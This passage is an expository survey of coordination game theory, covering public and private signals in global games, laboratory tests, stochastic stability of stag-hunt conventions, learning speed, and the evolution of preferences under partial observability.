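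They also cite a 1998 study of television advertising by Michael Chwe. Advertisers pay more per viewer for the Super Bowl than for programs with smaller audiences, and Chwe found that the companies paying this premium tend to sell things that people want more if others buy them too, such as the Apple Macintosh or beer. Battery makers have less reason to pay extra for viewers who know that many others are watching. The test depends on Chwe's own judgment of which products people want more when others buy them.

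### Why disclosure can help or harm

With private signals alone, the two buyers forgo a project worth 0.4 and invest in one worth 0.6. A sharp public forecast of 0.4 makes joint investment possible again, but a sharp public forecast of 0.6 makes it possible for both to stay out, each because it expects the other to. An organization that publishes precise information may therefore improve coordination or worsen it, and Morris and Shin's condition does not determine which equilibrium the agents will choose.

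Vague forecasts have a more predictable effect. With an error of 0.2, a forecast of 0.4 raises the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.73, so the agents forgo even more good projects than they would with no forecast. A forecast of 0.6 lowers the cutoff to 0.27.

In currency markets, the joint action is an attack, which benefits the traders and harms the central bank. Frank Heinemann's lecture slides, *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, describe how traders who expect a devaluation sell the currency, and how the extra supply puts pressure on the central bank. In critical cases the bank then devalues, although it would have kept the old rate if nobody had sold. Economists have therefore worried that more open central banks might make crises harder to predict.

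### A direct look at the other agent's messages

Agents can also learn what others know without a public announcement. In the electronic mail game, each agent must guess whether its last message arrived. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2018), in *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game*, point out that people in such situations often have more information. For example, a general who sends a messenger to an ally across the valley may see the first part of the trip, or see somebody enter the other camp.

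They model this as a second private signal. Each agent sees how many messages the other has received, but with probability ψ (psi) the number is one too high. In one version of their model, the same agent always learns first that the project is good, and this news counts as its first message. The following arrangement can then be an equilibrium:

- The first agent invests if it has received the news and at least one confirmation.
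- The second agent invests if it has received at least one message and sees that the first agent has received at least two.

The hard case is a second agent that has received one message and sees a count of two. If the count is correct, the first agent got its confirmation and will invest. If the count is one too high, the confirmation got lost and the first agent will stay out. Without seeing the count, the second agent would consider these possibilities about equally likely, which is too risky for a project worth 0.4. Seeing it makes the probability that the first agent will invest about 1 − ψ. The second agent needs this probability to be at least 60%, so it can invest if the count it sees is correct about 60% of the time. In general, when few messages get lost, the probability that the observed count is correct must be about as high as the belief threshold. This requirement doesn't get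 stricter as messages become more reliable, unlike the requirement for public signals, which depends on how accurate the private ones are.

Both agents staying out whatever they see remains an equilibrium, however good the view is. The agents must now also coordinate on how to use their information. In the arrangement above, the first agent relies on its own message count and the second on its view of that count. Grafenhofer and Kuhle prove that when the view is very precise, dividing the roles this way gives the agents a higher total payoff than having both use their two signals in the same way. But when the agents are equally likely to hear the news first, nothing in the game determines who should take which role.

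### Watching a queue form

People can also see what others are about to do. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2021), in *Observing Actions in Global Games*, study a bank run with a large number of depositors. Joining the run costs c, and everyone who joins gets 1 if the share of depositors running is larger than the bank's strength θ. If depositors have only private signals of θ, there is one equilibrium, in which the run succeeds whenever θ is below 1 − c. The accuracy of the signals does not change this.

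Suppose instead that each depositor gets a private, noisy reading of the share of depositors in the queue minus the bank's strength. More than one outcome is possible if the standard deviation of the error is below 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. A reading with an error of that size is imprecise, since the share in the queue can only vary between 0 and 1.

The reason is that a longer queue can draw in more depositors. If another 1% of depositors join, everyone's reading rises by 0.01 on average, which leads some others to join. At most another 1% will follow if the error is 0.40, but up to 2% will if it is 0.20, so in that case a queue that starts to grow can keep growing. The same 2π appears in Morris and Shin's condition because both conditions depend on the height of the bell curve at its peak.

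In *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games*, Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2019) give a simpler case, in which depositors receive separate readings of the queue and of the bank's strength. The queue reading is always off by less than half of all depositors. If everyone expects a complete run when the bank's strength is below some number t between 0 and 1, and no run otherwise, the queue will contain either everybody or nobody. Each depositor can tell which by checking whether the queue reading is above one-half. Joining pays off exactly when everyone else has joined. This works for every such t, so there are infinitely many equilibria.

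Governments and banks seem to see a benefit in limiting how well people can observe one another. Grafenhofer and Kuhle mention that banks traditionally had large lobbies, which kept queues off the street, and that governments facing unrest impose curfews and shut down social media.

These results concern a queue that forms before the bank opens, when people can still join or leave. The equilibrium is a queue that nobody wants to join or leave, given what they can see. Grafenhofer and Kuhle contrast this with earlier models in which agents see only past or irreversible actions. Those actions are informative about the bank's strength, so they work like any other private signal, and precise signals lead to a single equilibrium.

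For the two buyers, the closest equivalent would be seeing each other's draft orders. Grafenhofer and Kuhle give the similar example of investors who sign nonbinding letters of intent, but their model assumes that the agents in the queue are the ones who later act. Aumann's objection to promises also applies to drafts, because an agent that plans to hunt hare may have reason to submit a misleading draft.

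### Sharing signals makes a simple cutoff fail

*Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing* (Mahdavifar, Beirami and colleagues, 2015) shows that sharing signals complicates agents' strategies. In its model, every agent sees its own noisy signal of θ and a distorted copy of every other agent's signal. The paper proves that no equilibrium exists in which each agent simply compares its best estimate of θ with a cutoff.

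An example with the two buyers shows why. Suppose the distortion in the shared copies is three times as large as the error in the original signals. An agent should then weight its own signal by 10/11 and the copy by 1/11. The table shows two ways to arrive at an estimate of 0.5.

| Agent's own signal | Copy of partner's signal | Agent's estimate of θ | Expected estimate of partner |
|---|---|---|---|
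| 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The project looks equally good in both rows, but the partner is more likely to invest in the first. An agent should therefore be more willing to invest there, whereas a single cutoff on its estimate of θ gives the same decision in both rows. The proof uses a more extreme case in which, for any proposed cutoff, some combination of signals puts an agent's estimate just on one side while making the agent almost certain that the others' estimates are far on the other side.

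Mahdavifar and colleagues prove that a more complicated rule can still work if the noise is large enough. In this equilibrium, the required level of each signal depends on all the others the agent has seen. They find the rule by starting with a guess and repeatedly computing the best response. With three agents and the same three-to-one ratio of distortion to error, the calculation converged when the standard deviation of the original error was 3, 5 or 10, but not when it was 1. They conjecture that no symmetric rule of this kind exists at some noise levels. Agents that share accurate but imperfect information may therefore have no simple threshold strategy to agree on.

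### Public and private information in the laboratory

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared public and private information in an experiment. Their earlier working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes the sessions in detail. In groups of 15, 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona chose repeatedly between options A and B without communicating. Option A paid a fixed amount, either 20 or 50. Option B paid Y if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. The computer drew Y at random between 10 and 90, and a higher Y meant that fewer people had to choose B. In most sessions, B needed ten people when Y was 40 and five when Y was 60.

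Everyone saw Y in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each player saw only a private number within 10 of Y. Players made ten decisions in each of 16 rounds, and the safe payoff changed halfway through. After each round, they learned the true values of Y and how many people had chosen B.

Nearly everyone soon used a threshold, choosing A when the number was low and B when it was high. A lower threshold means better coordination, because the group takes the joint action, B, in more cases. The table compares the average thresholds of inexperienced players with the theoretical ones. The payoff-dominant threshold equals the safe payoff, because above that point everybody earns more if all choose B.

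| Safe payoff (also the payoff-dominant threshold) | Players needed when Y is 50 | Risk-dominant threshold | Observed, public information | Predicted, private signals | Observed, private signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 32.4 | 29.8 |
| 20 | 8 | 44.0 | 37.8 | 41.8 | 42.0 |
| 50 | 5 | 62.5 | 53.0 | 61.0 | 55.2 |
| 50 | 8 | 67.4 | 52.6 | 66.0 | 57.0 |

The rows in which B needed eight players are more reliable, since they include nine or ten groups for each type of information. The other two rows include only two groups each.

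The theory was most accurate with private signals and a safe payoff of 20, where the groups' thresholds were scattered around the predicted value and the average in the second row almost exactly matches it. When the safe payoff was 50, players with private signals coordinated much better than the theory predicts, choosing B from about 57 instead of the predicted 66. Players with public information did better still. Their average thresholds lay between the payoff-dominant and risk-dominant ones in every row, and with a safe payoff of 50 they came within three points of the best possible outcome. Even so, Heinemann and colleagues never saw a group settle on an equilibrium that needed more than 12 of its 15 members.

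The experiment also tested whether public information makes outcomes unpredictable. In the second row, with public information, any threshold from 20 to 76 could be an equilibrium, so different groups should have ended up far apart if self-fulfilling beliefs were important. The points at which B began to succeed had a standard deviation of 4.5 across the groups with public information and 4.0 across those with private signals. With a safe payoff of 50, the standard deviations were 2.2 and 2.8. The published article concludes that outcomes were about equally predictable under both conditions.

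Public information made the joint action somewhat more common. After allowing for other differences between sessions, the point at which B began to succeed was 2.45 lower with public information, which raised the chance of success by about three percentage points. This would help the two buyers but hurt a central bank, because B is the attack in the currency-market interpretation.

Individual mistakes were also rarer with public information. Players with private signals would have changed about 10% of their choices had they known the outcome. Random errors in the signals would have made 6% or 7% of choices mistaken even if everyone had used the same threshold, so poor coordination accounts for less than half of the mistakes.

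### Why people did better than the theory

The standard theory assumes that agents can reason through many levels of beliefs about beliefs. Heinemann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people rarely got past three levels. They think their players instead formed a rough idea of what the others would do and responded to it. The public-information results fit well if each player thought that every other player would independently choose B with probability of about two-thirds. In the rows where B needed eight players, the best thresholds under that belief are 40 and 52, and B began to succeed at averages of 40.5 and 52.8.

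This explanation's predictions came within two points of the observed outcome in 14 of 22 cases, compared with 8 for payoff dominance and 4 for risk dominance. However, Heinemann and colleagues chose the two-thirds figure after seeing the results, which they acknowledge gave the explanation an unfair advantage. The figure may also be specific to their experiment.

This kind of belief alone doesn't explain why private signals made players more cautious. In the first two rows of the table, the predicted threshold is about two points lower with private signals than with public information, but the observed threshold was about four points higher. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about Y and uncertainty about the other players add up in people's minds. Players facing both may choose B only at a higher Y, where it needs fewer people and is less risky.

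Experience also affected thresholds. When the safe payoff was 20, groups that had started with a safe payoff of 50 had thresholds about five points lower than groups that had started with 20. One possible reason is that B beats a safe payoff of 50 only at high values of Y, where fewer people need to choose B for it to succeed. Early success in this easier task may have made players trust the group more. The theoretical thresholds do not account for such an effect because they depend only on the current payoffs and signals.

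An earlier experiment by Antonio Cabrales, Rosemarie Nagel and Roc Armenter, published in 2007, gave the theory more support. Heinemann and colleagues report that players converged on the risk-dominant equilibrium with both public and private information, with no significant difference between the two conditions. But the risk-dominant choice in that game also had the best guaranteed payoff, so the players may simply have been avoiding the worst case. In the later experiment, where those two choices differed, no group came close to the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff. The earlier game also had only five possible states, which Heinemann and colleagues think may have been too few to reveal small effects of information.

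Heinemann and colleagues gave all their private signals the same precision, so they could not test directly how precision affects behavior. They suggest treating public information as a private signal with very little error. On that reading, players took the joint action more often when their signals were more precise, while the theory cited in the paper predicts the opposite. Heinemann and colleagues also conjecture that behavior changes gradually as private signals become more precise, although in theory the set of equilibria changes abruptly when the error reaches zero.

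## How conventions settle over repeated play

Agents that meet repeatedly can respond to what the others did last time without reasoning about each other's beliefs. Suppose ten buying agents play the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 every month, each with a random partner from the group. Each agent knows its own payoffs and learns how many of the ten hunted stag the month before. It assumes the same share will hunt stag this month and plays its best reply.

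The belief threshold in this game is 2/3. If seven or more agents hunted stag last month, all ten hunt stag this month. If six or fewer did, all ten hunt hare. After that, no agent has a reason to change, so the starting point determines which convention lasts.

Two models from 1993 let agents err occasionally, which changes the outcome. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993), every agent has a small chance in each period of departing from its usual rule. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010), a survey of this literature, mentions several possible reasons: a slip, a deliberate experiment, or a newcomer who doesn't know the history. These errors eventually move the group from either convention to the other, so the question becomes how much time it spends in each.

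### Counting the errors

The ten agents leave the hare convention only if at least seven of them err in the same month, while four errors are enough to make them leave the stag convention. The table shows the average time before each change, assuming every agent has the same independent chance of taking the wrong action.

| Error rate | Average wait before the group leaves stag | Average wait before the group leaves hare |
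|---|---|---|
| 5% | 970 months | 12 million months |
| 1% | 500,000 months | 860 billion months |

With a 5% error rate, the group spends about 99.99% of its time hunting hare. A lower error rate makes both changes less likely, but it reduces the chance of changing from hare to stag by a much larger factor, so the share of time spent hunting hare gets even closer to 100%. Only the hare convention keeps a positive share of the time as the error rate shrinks to zero, a property game theorists call stochastic stability.

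In a larger group, about two-thirds of the population must err at once to end the hare convention, and about one-third to end the stag convention. Because these fractions come from the belief threshold, Mailath and colleagues' model favors the risk-dominant convention in symmetric games with two actions. Static global games select the same outcome, but they do so because players are uncertain about payoffs. The ten buyers have no such uncertainty and never consider what the others believe.

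In Young's version, the agents see less of the history. Each round is played by one agent from each of two populations, such as buyers and sellers, and each agent sees only a random sample of recent rounds. Suppose an agent samples five of the last twenty rounds. If stag is the convention, two hare hunters in the sample are enough to make the agent hunt hare, because three stag hunters out of five is below the threshold. If hare is the convention, the agent hunts stag only if the sample includes at least four stag hunters. Switching to hare again takes fewer hunters than switching to stag, but the number needed depends on the size of the sample, not the size of the population.

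### How long the change takes

When agents respond to the whole population, the wait grows very quickly with population size. In a group of 100, 34 agents must err at once to end the stag convention. With an error rate of 5%, this happens about once in 8 billion billion rounds, which at one round per second is about 18 times the age of the universe. Hare is still the long-run prediction, but a group that starts with stag will keep hunting it for any practical length of time.

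Mailath and colleagues recognized this problem. Weidenholzer repeats their example of the QWERTY keyboard. Many people consider it inefficient, but it has too many users for independent experiments to displace it.

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that history has much less influence when agents interact only with a few neighbors. Suppose that the 100 agents stand in a circle and each plays with the agent on either side. An agent with one neighbor hunting stag and the other hunting hare will hunt hare, the risk-dominant action. Two adjacent hare hunters therefore keep hunting hare, and the stag hunters next to them switch to hare. With an error rate of 5%, such a pair appears somewhere on the circle in about one round in five. Hare then spreads by one agent in each direction per round and reaches everyone within about 50 rounds if nobody else errs.

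Moving from the hare convention to the stag convention is much harder than the reverse, because an agent hunts stag only if both of its neighbors do. Any two adjacent agents still hunting hare will cause hare hunting to spread again, so at least 50 of the 100 agents must hunt stag by mistake to end the hare convention.

Montanari and Saberi, in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, studied other networks and found a similar divide. Convergence is slow on well-connected networks, such as random ones, and fast on poorly connected ones that resemble a line or a grid. Extra connections slow the change because each agent waits for more agents to move first, although they usually help news travel.

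Laboratory evidence is partly consistent with this. *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* found that people in overlapping neighborhoods around a circle coordinated on the payoff-dominant outcome less often than people in closed groups. Neighborhood size on the circle made no difference in the long run.

A stag hunter on a circle also cannot avoid a neighbor who hunts hare. Weidenholzer describes a version of a model by Sanjeev Goyal and Fernando Vega-Redondo in which agents choose their partners, pay a fee for each one, and earn payoffs only from the partnerships they pay for. Suppose the fee is 1.5 in the running stag hunt example. Hare hunters still gain from partnering with everyone, since they earn 2 or 3 from each partner. Stag hunters choose only other stag hunters and avoid wasting fees on the rest. In a large group, stag then becomes the better choice once a third of the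 agents hunt it, instead of two-thirds, so it takes fewer errors to move the group from hare to stag than from stag to hare. Any fee between 1 and 2 also gives stag this advantage. This works only if agents can see who hunts stag before they choose partners.

### Copying whoever earned most

Agents who do not know the game well enough to work out a best reply can still copy what seems to work for others. *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996) models agents who meet random partners, compare the average payoffs each action earned, and switch to the more successful one. In the long run, these agents settle on the payoff-dominant convention.

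Suppose all ten buyers are hunting hare and two of them hunt stag by mistake. These two have a one-in-nine chance of meeting. If they do, they earn 4 each while everyone else earns 2, and the next month all ten hunt stag. Two errors can be enough to cause this switch in a group of any size.

If all ten have been hunting stag and one hunts hare by mistake, the hare hunter earns 3, but the nine stag hunters still average 3.6, even though one of them gets nothing. With two errors, hare hunters can at most tie with the stag hunters' average of 3. With three errors, if each hare hunter meets a stag hunter, the stag average falls to 2.3 and the convention can end. In a group of 100, ending the stag convention takes 21 errors.

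The result depends on luck in the matching. The agents in Mailath and colleagues' model also move toward the more successful action, but they compare averages over all possible pairings. By that measure, two stag hunters in a group of ten would average 0.4, against 2.2 for the hare hunters, so nobody would copy them.

Miękisz shows in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* that group size and timing also matter. In a group of four, a single hare hunter earns 3 while the three stag hunters average 2.7, so one error can end the stag convention, and hare is stochastically stable. Hare also prevails in very large groups if agents revise their choices one at a time and the error rate is fixed and low. Two stag hunters who happen to be matched then win over only one other agent before the next random matching. In a large group, average payoffs also stay close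 to their expected values, which favor hare until two-thirds of the agents hunt stag.

A buyer choosing a best reply needs to see the others' actions and know its own payoffs, while a buyer that imitates needs to see what the others earned. Comparing earnings helps only if the same outcome would be worth about as much to the imitating buyer's own company.

### When errors are more common under one convention

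All these counts assume that errors are equally likely under either convention. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, object that agents probably experiment less when they are doing well. Agents at hare/hare might try stag in the hope of a better outcome, but agents at stag/stag already have the best one available.

The table shows what happens to the ten buyers if they err more often under the hare convention.

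| Error rate at hare | Error rate at stag | Average wait before leaving hare | Average wait before leaving stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 110,000 months | 500,000 months |
| 1% | 0.1% | 860 billion months | 4.8 billion months |
| 1% | 0.01% | 860 billion months | 48 trillion months |

In the first row, the group spends about 82% of its time at stag. In the second, errors are still ten times as common at hare, but the group spends more than 99% of its time at hare. If the ratio between the error rates stays fixed, the number of errors needed to leave each convention determines the outcome once errors are rare enough. Stag is stochastically stable only if the error rate at stag shrinks much faster than the rate at hare. If the rate at hare is ε and the rate at stag is ε to the power a, four errors at stag are less likely than seven at hare when 4a is greater than 7, so a must be above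 1.75 for ten agents, or above about 2 in a large group. The last row uses an a of 2.

Bergin and Lipman prove the much more general result that, for any long-run outcome possible without errors, including any division of time between the two conventions, some set of error rates, all shrinking to zero, leads to that outcome. Rare errors therefore select a convention only under an assumption about how error rates vary.

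They conclude that predicting which convention will settle requires a model of why agents err. Different models can give opposite predictions, even in the running stag hunt example. If dissatisfied agents experiment more, errors are more common at hare. But if agents try harder to avoid larger losses, errors are more common at stag, where deviating alone lowers an agent's payoff by 1, compared with 2 at hare.

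This objection is weaker when players interact only with their neighbors. On a large circle, a few errors by adjacent players can end the stag convention, while the number needed to end the hare convention grows with the population. A moderate difference in error rates cannot offset this gap.

The number of mistakes needed to end a convention also depends on actions that no sensible agent would choose. Weidenholzer reports Chongmin Kim and Kam-Chau Wong's result that, when everybody interacts with everybody, adding a suitable action of this kind can make any of the original conventions stable. Suppose the ten buyers could also commit sabotage. The saboteur loses 60 whatever its partner does, a stag-hunting partner loses 20, and a hare-hunting partner loses 40. If one agent commits sabotage by mistake while the others hunt hare, stag becomes the better reply, averaging −2 against −2.2 for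 hare. One mistake now ends the hare convention, while ending the stag convention still takes four.

### How fast agents learn about payoffs

The buyers in these examples know their payoffs from the start. Koh, Li and Uzui (2025), in *Inertial Coordination Games*, leave out the errors and have the agents gradually learn what the joint action is worth. A very large population decides in each period whether to take a risky action, such as investing in a joint project. Its payoff in period t is

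θₜ = θ + λₜ₋₁,

where θ is a lasting value that never changes and λₜ₋₁ is the share of agents who took the risky action one period earlier. The safe action always pays c. If c is 1, investing is worth θ minus the share who stayed out last time. This is the earlier investment game with a delay, and investing is again risk-dominant when θ is above 1/2.

The delay fits some evidence from bank runs. Koh and colleagues cite Rajkamal Iyer and Manju Puri's study of an Indian bank, in which depositors' decisions to withdraw depended partly on how many others they thought had already withdrawn.

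Every agent knows the starting share λ₀, which can represent a shock such as a temporary subsidy. After that, agents observe neither their payoffs nor how many others invest. In each period, each agent receives a new private signal of θ and combines it with its earlier ones to estimate θ. Let ηₜ be the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The estimate's precision, 1/ηₜ², rises as the agent learns.

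Agents invest if their estimate is above a cutoff κₜ. In the first period they know λ₀, so the cutoff is 1 − λ₀. After that, they have to guess how many others invested in the previous period, and the cutoff follows

κₜ = κₜ₋₁ + √(ηₜ₋₁² + ηₜ²) × Φ⁻¹(1 − κₜ),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses the bell-curve function Φ. An agent at the new cutoff is indifferent if it expects a share 1 − κₜ to have invested last time. To form that expectation, it compares the old cutoff with its own estimate and allows for the errors in everyone's estimates.

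The cutoff always moves toward 1/2, where Φ⁻¹(1 − κₜ) is zero. But each step is proportional to the remaining errors, so the steps shrink faster when agents learn faster. If precision grows in proportion to t^p, the errors shrink in proportion to t^(−p/2). The sum of these errors over all periods is infinite if p is below 2, so the cutoff can reach 1/2. If p is above 2, the sum is finite and the cutoff stops before reaching 1/2.

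This is the idea behind Koh and colleagues' main theorem. If precision grows more slowly than quadratically, the risk-dominant action takes over in the limit for almost every value of θ, whatever the starting share. If precision grows faster than that, the other action persists for some range of values. The theorem requires a small margin on either side of the quadratic rate, so it does not cover growth at exactly that rate.

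Learning from independent signals of equal quality counts as slow because precision grows only in proportion to time. After 20 signals, an agent has 20 times the precision it had after one. Learning is slower still in the static global game, where agents receive a single signal and learn nothing afterward.

Pooling information counts as fast learning because precision grows exponentially, which eventually outpaces any quadratic growth. Suppose each agent receives one signal and then meets a new random partner every period, and the two share everything they know. Each meeting doubles an agent's precision, so after ten meetings an agent has the equivalent of 1,024 signals.

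In one of Koh and colleagues' examples, θ is 0.4 and 75% of agents invest at the start. Investing is therefore profitable in the first period, although staying out is risk-dominant. Suppose also that a single signal has an error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The formula then gives very different results for the two kinds of learning:

- With a new independent signal in each period, nearly everyone invests at first. The share falls to 85% in the tenth period, about half in the thirteenth and 1% in the twentieth.
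- With pooling, the cutoff rises from 0.25 but stops at about 0.35. This is below 0.4, so nearly everyone keeps investing forever.

The shock persists in the second case because the agents soon become so sure of θ that each can tell almost exactly what the others did. Since nearly everyone invested in the last period, investing is again the better choice. In the first case, the agents remain uncertain enough that those with the lowest estimates of θ don't invest, which makes investing less attractive in the next period to those with slightly higher estimates. Koh and colleagues compare fast private learning to a public signal, since both bring agents close to common knowledge.

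Fast learning can also preserve a bad start. If the project is worth 0.6 but only 25% of agents invest at first, those who pool their information never take it up, while those with independent signals eventually do. Pooling therefore helps a group that starts with the better action but harms it otherwise. Koh and colleagues show that moving the more accurate signals to earlier periods makes the starting share more influential.

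They also find that independent signals can produce abrupt changes. If each signal is very accurate, nearly all agents keep the old action for a long time and then change within a short period. The agents' private learning would be enough to explain the change, even if no piece of news caused it.

### Designing agents to find the better convention

A designer who controls the learning rule can try to steer agents toward a good convention, but the agents may have to learn from poor observations. Boutilier (2013), in *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, considers agents that share an objective but cannot see which actions the others intended. In one example, two agents score a point if they both end up on the left or both end up on the right, and each goes the wrong way 10% of the time. They see where they both ended up but not which way the other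 meant to go, so a run of wrong moves can make them abandon a convention they had already reached. Boutilier proposes that agents use the evidence available to all of them to rule out joint actions until only one convention remains, and then stop learning.

Wang and Sandholm's *Learning Near-Pareto-Optimal Conventions in Polynomial Time* studies two agents who see each other's actions but start without knowing the payoffs, which they observe only with noise. The agents may prefer different conventions. The goal is a convention close to Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other convention would be better for both agents by more than a small margin.

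In the simpler version, each agent also sees the other's payoffs. The agents first try actions at random until they can estimate the whole payoff table well enough to tell which joint actions are conventions. In its copy of the table, each agent then keeps the payoffs of the Pareto-optimal conventions and replaces all the others with a single low number.

In the running stag hunt, only the payoff of 4 for stag/stag would remain. An agent using this table no longer treats hare as a safe choice, because hunting hare with a hare hunter appears worth no more than hunting stag alone. The agents then apply a variant of Young's learning rule to the altered table until they have played the same convention several times in a row, after which they keep to it.

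In the harder version, neither agent sees the other's payoffs or wants to reveal which convention it prefers. Each agent shows the other the conventions by playing its best reply to each of the other's actions in turn. Each then keeps its own payoffs for its best replies and replaces the rest with zero. In the stag hunt, this leaves 4 for stag/stag, 2 for hare/hare and 0 for a mismatch. The probability of the other agent playing stag above which stag is the better choice falls from 2/3 to 1/3, so stag becomes risk-dominant.

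The agents now use Young's rule with occasional errors. An agent switches from hare to stag if one-third of its sample changes, but about two-thirds must change for it to switch back, so errors favor the better convention. Wang and Sandholm prove that, in tables altered this way, a convention is never stochastically stable if another is better for both agents. Two agents can therefore reach a good convention without learning what the other wants.

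The agents must also stop making errors at the same time, or one might settle on a convention while the other is still experimenting. Wang and Sandholm solve this with a shared hash function, a formula that always turns the same input into the same random-looking number. Both agents feed it the recent joint actions and the number of rounds played, so they get the same random numbers without sending messages and commit to the same convention in the same round.

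The method succeeds with high probability in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of actions and the accuracy required. But both agents must run the same algorithm with the same hash function and settings, and both must act on altered payoffs instead of their real ones. In the simpler version, an agent whose partner always hunted hare would keep hunting stag and earn 0 every round, although it could earn 2 by hunting hare.

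## When objectives are themselves selected and only sometimes visible

In the models so far, agents changed their actions or beliefs while their objectives stayed fixed. But objectives can spread too. If one buying agent earns more than the rest because of its objective, other companies may copy the agent. Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992.

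The approach separates what an agent wants from how well it does. An agent picks the action that best serves its own preferences, which can be anything. A table of material payoffs then determines how successful the agent is, and preferences that earn more become more common. For example, an agent that prefers hunting stag whatever its partner does will hunt stag even with a hare hunter. It will then earn 0 instead of the 2 it would get from hunting hare, so few others will probably imitate it.

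The same preference can benefit an agent if its partners see it. An ordinary agent that knows its partner will always hunt stag does best to hunt stag too, and both earn 4. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) therefore treats visibility as a variable. Agents from a large population meet in random pairs. Each sees its partner's preferences with probability p, the observability, and otherwise knows only how common each preference is in the population. The two agents' observations are independent, so an agent that sees its partner's preferences cannot tell whether its partner has seen its own.

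### What counts as stable

A state of the population consists of the preferences present, their shares, and the equilibrium that the agents play. Dekel and colleagues call a state stable if all the preferences present earn the same on average and no small group of newcomers with a different preference can earn more. When newcomers arrive, the incumbents go on treating each other as before, or very nearly. But encounters with newcomers may settle into any equilibrium, so the state is unstable if even one of those equilibria lets the newcomers earn more than the incumbents.

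In this model, an outcome is efficient if agents who all use the same strategy could not earn more by all switching to another. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, only stag/stag is efficient. Stag/stag and hare/hare are both strict equilibria, meaning an agent would earn less by deviating alone.

| Observability | General result | Stable conventions in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | Stable outcomes must be efficient, and efficient strict equilibria are stable | Stag |
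| p close to 1 | The same, for outcomes without randomizing | Stag |
| p close to 0 | Stable outcomes without randomizing must be Nash equilibria, but inefficient strict equilibria may be unstable | Stag and hare |
| p = 0 | Stable outcomes must be Nash equilibria, and all strict equilibria are stable | Stag and hare |

The third row's entry for the stag hunt depends on the payoffs, as the next calculation shows.

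### How recognition undermines the hare convention

Suppose everyone hunts hare and preferences are fully visible. A few newcomers arrive who hunt hare with the incumbents and stag with each other. They earn 2 from incumbents, like everybody else, and 4 from each other, so they do better than incumbents however few they are. Arthur Robson described this mechanism in 1990, and economists call it the secret handshake. The newcomers' preferences need not be especially cooperative. A slight visible difference is enough for newcomers to recognize each other.

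No such group can invade the stag convention, since no outcome has a payoff above 4. Heller and Mohlin (2019) find in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* that an outcome that is both a Nash equilibrium and has the highest total payoff can be stable at any level of observability. Visibility can therefore destabilize only the worse convention here, which is hare, whereas rare random errors favored hare when agents responded to the previous month's play.

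With partial visibility, newcomers sometimes recognize a partner who doesn't recognize them. Suppose they hunt stag only when they recognize another newcomer. When two of them meet, both recognize each other with probability p² and earn 4 each. With probability p(1 − p) an agent recognizes its partner without being recognized, hunts stag alone and earns 0. The reverse is equally likely and pays 3. With probability (1 − p)² neither recognizes the other and both earn 2. The average is

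4p² + 3p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)² = 2 + 3p² − p.

The gain over hunting hare is 3p² − p, which is positive only if p is above 1/3.

| p | Both recognize | Only one recognizes | Neither recognizes | Average payoff between newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 32% | 64% | 1.92 |
| 1/3 | 11% | 44% | 44% | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 2.25 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 3.12 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4.00 |

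One-sided recognition lowers a pair's combined payoff, because a mismatched pair earns 3 while two hare hunters earn 4. When p is low, nearly all recognition is one-sided.

Other newcomers do no better when p is 1/3 or less, provided the incumbents always hunt hare. They would nearly always lose 2 by hunting stag with a partner they haven't recognized, because nearly every partner is an incumbent. They can therefore hunt stag with each other with a probability q of at most p. The gain from this, 3q² − q, is never positive when q is 1/3 or less, so hare is stable up to p = 1/3 and unstable above it.

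When p is between 1/3 and 2/3, the newcomers also need unusual preferences. A newcomer that recognizes its partner thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability p. If it cared only about its own material payoff, it would hunt stag only if p were at least 2/3. A group of newcomers that hunts stag anyway does better than the incumbents, although each member would earn more by hunting hare while the others hunt stag.

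The gain depends heavily on whether the two observations are independent. If two newcomers always either both recognized each other or both failed to, their gain would be 2p, which is positive for any p above zero. A badge that acts as a public signal therefore helps them much more than two private observations with the same success rate.

### When a little visibility is enough

The abstract of the 2007 article mentions a notable exception near p = 0, which is that inefficient strict equilibria may fail to be stable with any positive observability, however small. An earlier working paper of the same title, *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2004), specifies that some of these equilibria are risk-dominant. Not every inefficient strict equilibrium fails this way, since the hare convention in the running example survives until p reaches 1/3.

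Which case applies depends on the total payoff of a mismatched pair. When p is tiny, two newcomers almost never both recognize each other, so recognition mostly turns two safe actions into a mismatch. The newcomers still gain if a mismatched pair's total payoff is at least that of two agents who both play safe. Suppose the payoff for hare were 3.5 beside a stag hunter and 1 beside another hare hunter, with the stag payoffs unchanged. Hare would still be risk-dominant, averaging 2.25 against 2 for stag, but a mismatch would yield a total of 3.5 and two hare hunters only 2. The newcomers' gain would be 1.5p + 1.5p², so any positive p would make the hare convention unstable.

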